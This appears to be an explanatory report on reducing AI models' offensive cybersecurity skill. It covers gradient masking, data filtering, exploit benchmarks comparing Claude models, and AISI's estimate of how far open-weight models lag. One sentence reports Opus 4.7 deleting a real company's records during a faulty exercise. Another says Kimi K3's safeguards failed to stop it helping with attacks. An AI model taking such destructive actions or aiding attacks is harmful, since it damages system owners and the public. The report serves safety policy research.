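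Shilov and colleagues propose a method that tolerates more mistakes, called selective gradient masking. A gradient is the set of adjustments that a training example would make to a model's parameters. The method controls which parameters each example can adjust:

1. Before training, the developer reserves a small part of the model for the dangerous subject. In one experiment, this was 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 hidden units in each layer.
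2. When an example is clearly about the dangerous subject, the developer sets the gradient for all other parameters to zero, so that only the reserved part learns from it.
3. When an example is clearly harmless, the developer switches off the reserved part, so that the rest of the model learns to work without it.
4. When the label is uncertain, the whole model trains normally.
5. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero, which deletes what they learned.

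Labelling mistakes do less damage here than in filtering because, once the reserved part has begun to specialise in the dangerous subject, unlabelled examples of that subject mostly change the reserved part too. Shilov and colleagues tested this by training a small model on stories in English and Spanish and then removing its knowledge of Spanish. When they deliberately left some Spanish stories unlabelled, their method removed Spanish better than filtering did, though the model's English was slightly worse.

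The idea comes from *Gradient Routing* (2024), which describes a similar experiment on virology. The researchers routed 20 words and word fragments, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to a small part of a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Deleting that part harmed the model's performance on biological-threat text much more than on ordinary educational text. Routing the 20 words had therefore also concentrated related knowledge in that part.

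Shilov and colleagues also removed biology from a model trained on the English Wikipedia. They then measured how much biology text it took to bring the model back to the level of one that had never had anything removed:

| Method | Biology text needed to restore the knowledge |
|---|---|
| RMU, an unlearning method | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Filtering out medicine, chemistry and environment articles as well | 92 million tokens |
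| Selective gradient masking | 92 million tokens |

The effect of masking lasted as long as that of the strictest filter, and the model kept more of its other knowledge. Masking made training about 6% less efficient. The result is promising, but the model had only 254 million parameters.

Unlike filtering, this method can produce two models from one training run, one with the dangerous skill and one without it. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that a developer could offer the full model to trusted users and the reduced one to everyone else. This would make vetted access more robust, because anyone who stole the reduced model would get neither the skill nor an easy way to restore it. The developer would still have to guard the full model.

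### Why security skill may be harder to remove

O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which filtering out toxic and other harmful text sometimes made models easier to manipulate. They suspect that filtering works on precise knowledge that appears in only a few documents, but fails on general tendencies that don't depend on such knowledge. One example of precise knowledge is which mutations let a flu virus spread through the air. A model that has never read about the experiments that identified these mutations can't easily work out what they are.

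Some security knowledge is similar, such as the details of a particular published flaw. But much of the skill is reading code carefully. To find the flaw in the weather server, a model needs to understand that copying 500 characters into a space for 100 will overwrite something else. Lessons on writing safe programs explain this. A filter that removed those lessons would make the model more likely to write a server with the same flaw, and less able to patch it.

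The filtered biology models did well when they were given passages to work from, which is also a bad sign for using filtering to limit security skills. An agent looking for flaws in a program nearly always has something to work from, since it can read the program and run it to see what happens. If filtering removes remembered facts but leaves understanding intact, such an agent would lose relatively little ability.

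Confining the skill to a part of the model that can be deleted would probably have the same problem. That part would learn whatever only the exploit examples could teach. The rest of the model would still learn from ordinary code how computers store data and how to trace a crash, and it would keep that knowledge after the developer deleted the reserved part.

The closest thing to a direct test comes from Moonshot, whose Kimi K3.1 Pro scored about nine tenths as high on the company's own security test as a similar version trained without the restrictions. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, by contrast, fell to chance on their harder biology test. But the tests are very different, and Moonshot's filter may have missed a lot. A fairer experiment would apply increasingly strict filters and measure exploit-building, patching and ordinary programming each time. If all three declined together,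 removing the skill would hurt defenders about as much as attackers.

### Claude models without security training

Anthropic has tried to limit security skill in some of the models it sells to everyone. When it released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities" during training. The announcement doesn't describe the method or report a measured effect. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on the model's system card, judged its security skill similar to that of Opus 4.6, although the newer model was more capable overall. This is consistent with the effort having worked a little, but it might have happened anyway, because general improvements don't raise every skill equally. Opus 4.7 still had enough skill to delete a real company's records during a faulty security exercise.

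For Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, Anthropic left security tasks out of the training on purpose, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*. This is milder than filtering, because a model can still learn about security from ordinary text and code. Anthropic compared both with Claude Mythos 5 in its system card for Opus 5, with the safeguards switched off:

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
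| ExploitBench: complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets where the model at least caused a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox 147: attempts that produced a complete exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| CyScenarioBench: multi-stage operations completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

The difference between the first two models is the strongest evidence here that security skill improves with general skill. Anthropic avoided training either model on security tasks, but complete exploits on ExploitBench rose from 2 to 99. Opus 5 also more than doubled its predecessor's score on Frontier-Bench, a test that includes software engineering. Leaving out security tasks may therefore keep the skill low in one generation of models but not in the next.

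The comparison with Mythos 5 is more encouraging. Opus 5 was almost as good at finding flaws but clearly worse at exploiting them, which is close to what defenders would want from a model that anyone can use. Leaving out security tasks may have contributed to this gap, but these results don't show by how much. The two models differ in other ways, and Anthropic said that it hadn't specifically trained the earlier Mythos Preview for security either.

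A model that is worse at building exploits can still do harm. Britain's AISI tested an early version of Opus 5 on a simulated company network, and the model completed the whole attack in 8 of 10 attempts, about as well as Mythos 5. The network was weakly secured, and an attacker can often get through such a network without a sophisticated new exploit. Opus 5's weaker exploit-building would therefore make more difference to the safety of a well-maintained browser than to that of a neglected office network.

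### How far open-weight models trail

If developers can't remove security skill without ruining a model for programming, capable open-weight models will have it too. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

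It used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as reverse engineering a program or exploiting a website, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier.

The second was an attack on a simulated company network, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and had not been among the best closed models even when new. The headline range therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was more than seven months behind on long attacks.

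AISI relies less on the network results because it had fewer networks than short tasks, and when a model got stuck, AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked the security skill or had trouble keeping track of a long job. The networks had no active defenders. On the other hand, AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

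The gap is less reassuring when cost is taken into account. A full attempt on the network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Someone with $85 could make one attempt with Opus 4.5 or about 71 with DeepSeek. Repeated attempts help if a model succeeds occasionally, though not if it lacks the skill entirely. The low-budget criminal in Zhuo and colleagues' argument would make money by running many cheap attempts and profiting from the few that succeed.

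The estimate compares open-weight models with closed ones from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought unusually large advances. If the same gap applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight model would have matched it between August and November. AISI warns against predicting this from its results, and the next test supports that warning. The Decoder reports that British and American government testers found Moonshot's Kimi K3 better than GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models at building exploits. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from helping with attacks.

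A gap of a few months also has to be compared with the time defenders need to fix flaws. Almost seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, many of the flaws it had found in open-source software were probably still unfixed, so anyone running the next capable model could find them too.

### Whether to release security models openly

Open-weight models have advantages for defenders. Defenders can turn to one when a closed model blocks urgent work, as Hugging Face found in July. They can also adapt it to their own networks, and nobody can withdraw or change it without warning. Researchers also need weights to study how models work, and the 56 models with hidden behaviours in AuditBench were all versions of an open-weight model.

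Security companies have released models for similar reasons. In 2025 Cisco released Foundation-Sec-8B, a small Llama model trained further on security text. Cisco intended it for jobs such as summarising alerts and deciding which vulnerabilities to fix first. Cisco's published tests mostly measured security knowledge, such as whether the model could match the description of a flaw to the right category. A small model that does this well can save an analyst time, but it is much less useful to an attacker than an agent that can build an exploit and break into a network.

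The case against open release is that nobody can reverse it. A developer that discovers misuse of a closed model can ban the user, improve the classifier or withdraw the model. AISI points out that after an open release, people can remove the safeguards and run copies unmonitored. The harm from a mistake can therefore continue for as long as the model is worth using, rather than the few weeks it might last with a closed model.

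The harm from releasing an open model depends on what attackers can already get. A model that is no better at attacks than existing open models gives defenders the advantages of open weights and attackers little that is new. A model that is well ahead, as GPT-6 Cyber was in November, would give every criminal group a skill that only a few organisations had before, while most of the flaws it could exploit were still unpatched. Developers could reasonably release the first kind now and hold back the second until maintainers have had time to patch those flaws.

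Filtering could make this choice easier if it worked on security skill, because a developer could then release a strong programming model that was poor at building exploits. Until that is demonstrated, developers who want to release an open-weight model should test its ability to carry out attacks both before and after further training, since users will be able to train it too.
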